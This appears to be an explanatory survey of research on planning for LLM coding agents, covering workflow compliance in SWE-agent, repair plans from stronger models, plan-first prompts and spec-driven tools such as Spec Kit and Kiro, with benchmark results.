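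The safest approach is to let the model reason freely and write the program in an ordinary code block, then have software put it into JSON. If a model has to do the formatting, it can do so after it finishes reasoning or in a second call. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on a letter-joining puzzle. Four scored 13 to 21 percentage points higher when they reasoned freely and then formatted the answer under constraints than when they reasoned inside JSON. One did about equally well either way, and Qwen3-8B did 6 points better inside JSON. Developers who need JSON can measure its effect by running their own tasks with no format, with a request for JSON, and with JSON enforced.

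## Plans for coding agents that work on whole repositories

In the experiments described so far, the model wrote one program, sometimes preceded by a plan. A coding agent works in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file, running a command or editing code. The software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. Fixing one bug in a real project can take dozens of these steps.

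When a model writes a single function, the code comes straight after the plan. An agent working on a whole repository may read its plan at the start, then take in thousands of lines of code, error messages and test results before it edits anything. It can skip parts of the plan or override it, and the scaffold usually doesn't prevent this.

"Plan" also has two meanings here. A workflow is a general procedure for every task, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and contains nothing about the solution to a particular task. A repair plan is specific to one task and can contain most of the solution, such as the faulty function and the change it needs.

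### The standard workflow and how to measure compliance

SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, includes a four-phase workflow in its instructions to the model:

1. Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: run the reproduction test and further new tests on the edited code.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow this workflow and whether it helps them. They ran SWE-agent 16,991 times, using four models and eight versions of the workflow. Nearly all the runs used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The rest used a few issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to limit overlap with models' training data.

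They labelled each action with its phase and calculated three scores between 0 and 1 for every run:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once.
- Order compliance (POC) is the number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It falls when the agent does things the plan doesn't mention.

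The overall score is their geometric mean:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

Suppose an agent reads two files, edits the code, writes and runs a new test, and then runs the project's existing tests. It has navigated, patched and validated but has not reproduced the bug, so its phase compliance is 3/4. Those three phases first appear in the planned order, so its order compliance is also 3/4. Running existing tests is not in the plan, so the plan and the run together contain five phases, four of them planned, and phase fidelity is 4/5. The overall score is the cube root of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8, or about 0.77.

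Order compliance depends on the longest sequence of phases that follows the planned order. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that failed to fix the bug had tried to reproduce it before reading the code. Navigation, reproduction, patching and validation first appeared at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in that list has three numbers, such as 1, 8, 10, so the score is 3/4.

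These scores measure only the form of a run. A useless reproduction test counts as much as a good one, and running the project's existing tests lowers the score even though it is good practice.

The table shows how often each model solved the SWE-bench Verified issues with the standard workflow, and its average compliance on the issues it solved and on those it failed to solve.

| Model | Issues solved (%) | Compliance, solved | Compliance, failed |
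|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Compliance was slightly higher on solved issues for three of the models, and the difference was statistically significant for DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral AI. But issue difficulty complicates the comparison. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the workflow more closely on hard ones, so it was more compliant overall when it failed. Among hard issues alone, its average compliance was 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Comparing average compliance is therefore a poor way to find out whether the workflow helps, and changing the workflow is a better test.

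### Eight versions of the workflow

| Version | Effect on the share of issues solved |
|---|---|
| Standard workflow | Baseline |
| No workflow | Fell for all four models |
| Without reproduction | Fell for all four, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Without validation | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger fall for DeepSeek-V3, a very low score for DeepSeek-R1 |
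| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except for a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching before reproduction | Moderate falls for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, little change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard workflow, repeated every five steps | Rose for all four models |

Removing the workflow did little harm to GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed it anyway. Without it, the DeepSeek models tended to go straight from reading the code to patching it, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell substantially. DeepSeek-R1 had benefited most from the workflow, despite being among the models that followed it least closely.

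Giving an agent only part of a workflow can be worse than giving it none. When the instructions listed every phase except reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no workflow, apparently because they treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase.

DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret, because small changes to the workflow disrupted its use of tools. Without the reproduction phase, it wrote malformed tool calls on 349 of the 500 issues, which led to repeated errors and ended the runs. Adding a harmless summary at the end had the same effect on 413 issues. Those low scores mostly reflect formatting failures, so they are weak evidence about planning.

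The extra tests seem to have hurt DeepSeek-V3 for a different reason. Running a project's whole test suite at the start produces long output, and the agent then worked on the test environment instead of the bug. The two models that already ran existing tests unprompted lost very little.

Reminding agents of the workflow every five steps was the only change that helped all four models. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues expected the reminders to keep agents following their original instructions as the context grew. But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so it can't explain the gains of the other three. The researchers suggest that the reminders bring agents back to the repair when they drift, for example by exploring unrelated directories.

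### Issues solved only without the workflow

Each model also solved some issues only without the workflow: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1, 96 in total. Many of these successes were luck. When the researchers ran the standard workflow three times, each model solved between 99 and 213 issues in some runs but not in others. After the researchers excluded issues with inconsistent results, only 31 of the 96 remained.

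Even some of the 31 may be due to chance. An agent with a 30% chance of fixing a bug will fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

The researchers read through these runs and found a common cause. Under the workflow, the agent has to reproduce the bug first, and writing a test that does so can be harder than fixing the bug. The agent wrote a faulty test and kept editing the code to satisfy it, but the test kept failing. Without the workflow, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes remembered the patch from its training data, which is plausible because OpenAI's audit found that models could reproduce some of this benchmark's fixes from memory. Because a reproduction test can itself be wrong, the agent should check it against the bug report if several sensible patches fail it.

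### Lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro

On SWE-bench Pro, average compliance fell by 13% across all models and workflows. The researchers attribute this to harder issues that models are less likely to have seen in training. With the standard four-phase workflow, the agents spent most of their effort repeatedly reading and patching code, and often never reached validation. They also gave up early on writing reproduction tests and checked their patches with the project's existing tests instead.

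The 13% figure is weak evidence, because it comes from 31 issues. The researchers started with 266 Python issues and kept those that at least one model had solved with the standard workflow, since success rates on the full set were close to zero. SWE-bench Pro also differs from SWE-bench Verified in both difficulty and familiarity, so they can't separate the two effects. If the models had partly memorised how to work through SWE-bench Verified, their compliance there would overstate how well they follow instructions on new projects.

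### A plan that the agent keeps up to date

An agent can also write its own plan and revise it as it works. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold that let them switch planning on and off while holding everything else fixed. With planning on, the model writes a plan before acting and revises it through a dedicated tool. The scaffold adds the current plan to the model's input at every step as a reminder.

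One study tested planning with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Planning raised the weaker models' success rates at some extra cost, mainly by keeping them working long enough to attempt an edit. The stronger models' success rates barely changed, but their runs became cheaper because they did less redundant checking after the edit.

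Strong models also had little accuracy to gain from a plan when writing single functions. The saving is new, because asking for a plan before a short function adds tokens, while a plan for a long run can help the agent recognise when it has finished.

### Repair plans from a stronger model

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested plans written for each issue. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B fix the SWE-bench Verified issues inside Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding tool, and changed only which model wrote the plan. The planner could explore the project but not edit it, and its plan then went into Qwen3-Coder-30B's prompt.

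| Planner | Pass@1 (%) | Issues solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 214 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2 | 241 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 | 246 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0 | 271–280 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 289 |

Sonnet's plans raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score by 15 percentage points, and the model's own plans raised it by 5.4. The paper credits the gains solely to the quality of the plans, but runs with a plan also had up to 500 extra turns to explore the code first. Every run then had up to 100 turns to write the fix. The extra exploration probably accounts for some of the 27 additional issues the model solved with its own plans. The gap of 48 issues between its own plans and Sonnet's is better evidence for the value of a strong planner, since both planners had the same turn limit.

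As with single functions, much of this gain may come from plans that restate the planner's own answer, and Sonnet may have memorized some of the fixes. The paper gives no score for Sonnet working alone, so readers can't tell how much performance was lost when the smaller model carried out Sonnet's plans.

Sonnet's plans also worked better than those from Opus, the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may have been more explicit and so better suited to a 30-billion-parameter coder. The difference of 9 to 18 issues could also be noise, given how much Liu, Dehghan and colleagues' results varied from run to run.

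Models gained less from their own plans outside this set-up. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 1.4 points in OpenCode, another terminal tool, and 1.8 points in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines. Two other open models gained 1.8 to 2.4 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Planning helped in all seven comparisons, but a gain of 1.4 points is only seven issues.

Training could replace part of the planning step. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, planned a fix for an issue before making it. In Claude Code, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% without a plan and to 55.8% with its own plan, close to what Opus's plans had achieved. In OpenCode, it scored 47.6% without a plan and 49.4% with one, compared with 46.0% before training. The researchers did not train a comparison model on successful runs without planning,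 so the gains may come partly from training on good repairs of any kind.

#### When to provide the plan

A plan written at the start can't draw on what the agent later discovers. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-coder made its first edit to the project's code a median of 60% of the way through a run. Their method blocks that first edit and sends the record of the run so far to a stronger model without tools, which writes one repair plan from it. The agent then continues with the plan added to its conversation and can choose a different edit.

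Planning with GPT-5.6 Sol improved the resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified by 16.8% in OpenHands, although the abstract doesn't specify whether that is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The researchers also restored failed runs to a point just before the first edit and added a plan. This rescued 79 of 223 runs (35.4%), though some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without a plan. Resuming used 33–41% fewer of the agent's tokens than restarting, because the agent kept what it had learned from its investigation.

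### Asking an agent to plan before it codes

Developers can also simply tell an agent to plan first. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark of 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent extends its own code to meet a new specification, so its earlier decisions affect later work. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text. Later stages add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that writes everything for Python at the first stage will have to rewrite much of it.

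The researchers measured two aspects of code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few large functions. Each function f has a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and two with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.8.

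Each cell in the table gives the figure for a prompt that only asked the agent to solve the problem, followed by the figure for the plan-first prompt. "All tests" is the percentage of stages at which the program passed every test, including those from earlier stages. "Core tests" counts only the tests for behaviour that the current specification states or shows explicitly.

| Model | All tests (%) | Core tests (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage ($) |
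|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2 → 8.2 | 60.7 → 62.2 | 0.64 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 9.7 | 62.8 → 63.3 | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.72 → 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 → 8.2 | 66.8 → 67.3 | 0.49 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.25 | 1.51 → 1.61 |

The plan-first prompt produced tidier code but fewer fully correct programs. Across the three models, the number of stages that passed every test fell from 72 to 51 out of 588, while the number that passed the core tests rose from 373 to 378. With the prompt, the agents seem to have handled the stated requirements about as well as they did without it, but missed more of the unusual cases. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can also fail every later stage of the same problem. The fall in fully correct stages therefore overstates the number of new errors.

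Planning can't take all the credit for this improvement, because the prompt also tells the agent to write a simple solution, check every edge case, refactor and follow a list of style rules. Orlanski and colleagues also tested a prompt with similar style rules but no request for a plan. It reduced erosion further for all three models, to 0.42, 0.28 and 0.21, so the style rules probably account for most of the improvement in quality. The models also ran at high reasoning effort, so they probably planned privately even without being asked. With both prompts, the code still got worse on average as the stages went on.

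### Plan modes and written specifications in coding tools

Several coding tools now have built-in planning. Thangarajah and colleagues describe Claude Code's Plan Mode and OpenCode's Plan agent as separate phases in which the agent produces a structured plan before it changes any code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which the main agent hands planning to a second agent that can read files but has no tools for changing them. The user then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. After approval, the main agent carries out the steps and tracks its progress. An earlier version instead switched the main agent into a read-only mode, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back, so a person had to step in.

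Removing the editing tools enforces this planning phase, because the agent can't use them even if it ignores an instruction not to edit. SWE-agent's workflow isn't enforced this way. Once the user approves the plan, however, the agent can depart from it as it could from any other plan.

Specification tools spread the planning over several documents. In GitHub's Spec Kit, according to *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), `/specify` turns a request into a detailed specification, `/plan` produces a technical design and `/tasks` divides the design into pieces of work. The developer reviews each document before the next step, and the agent then writes the code task by task. Amazon's Kiro has similar stages for requirements, design and tasks. For a password-reset feature, the requirements might state that a link expires after an hour, the design might say where the program stores the expiry time,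 and one task might be to reject expired links.

The tools differ in how long they keep the specification. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which presents a rival tool, reports that Kiro deletes its specifications once a feature ships, while Spec Kit in practice creates a new branch for each change. Tessl treats the specification as the source to maintain and regenerates the code from it. A specification that nobody updates will eventually stop matching the code, and an agent that relies on it could undo later changes.

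#### Independent evidence for these tools

Thangarajah and colleagues ran the closest test of a plan mode, in which a model working inside Claude Code planned before editing. But they used their own planning prompts and open models instead of Claude, so the experiment doesn't measure the results most users of Plan Mode get.

The evidence for specification tools is weaker. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added steps to a Spec Kit workflow that look up facts in the project and check each document against it. Over 128 runs covering 32 features, these steps raised a language model's rating of the work by 0.15 on a five-point scale. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues from the same source as SWE-bench Verified, they improved the result by 1.7%, to 58.2%. This shows a small benefit from grounding the documents in the code, but not whether writing the documents helped.

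*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 experienced engineers on three web projects, and presents it as an illustration, not a controlled experiment. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), which compares six frameworks, identifies Spec Kit's biggest weakness as its dependence on the agent interpreting its documents well. The SWE-agent runs showed the same weakness, as agents skipped some phases even though they had only four to follow.

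Developers seem to use spec-driven development selectively and to write specifications that mix what the program should do with how to build it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) drew on 21 interviews and 266 repositories and found both patterns, according to the summary in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026).

Even if a written plan doesn't improve test results, it can be useful because a person can correct it before the agent changes anything. *Waypoint* (2026) warns that greater autonomy for agents can improve correctness while leaving developers with a poorer understanding of the changes. Reviewing a plan is one way to keep some of that understanding. At Atlassian, according to Thangarajah and colleagues, engineers approved 82% of the plans that an AI planner wrote for 663 real work items. They could step in on the other 18% before any code was written,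 though approval alone doesn't show that a plan was right.
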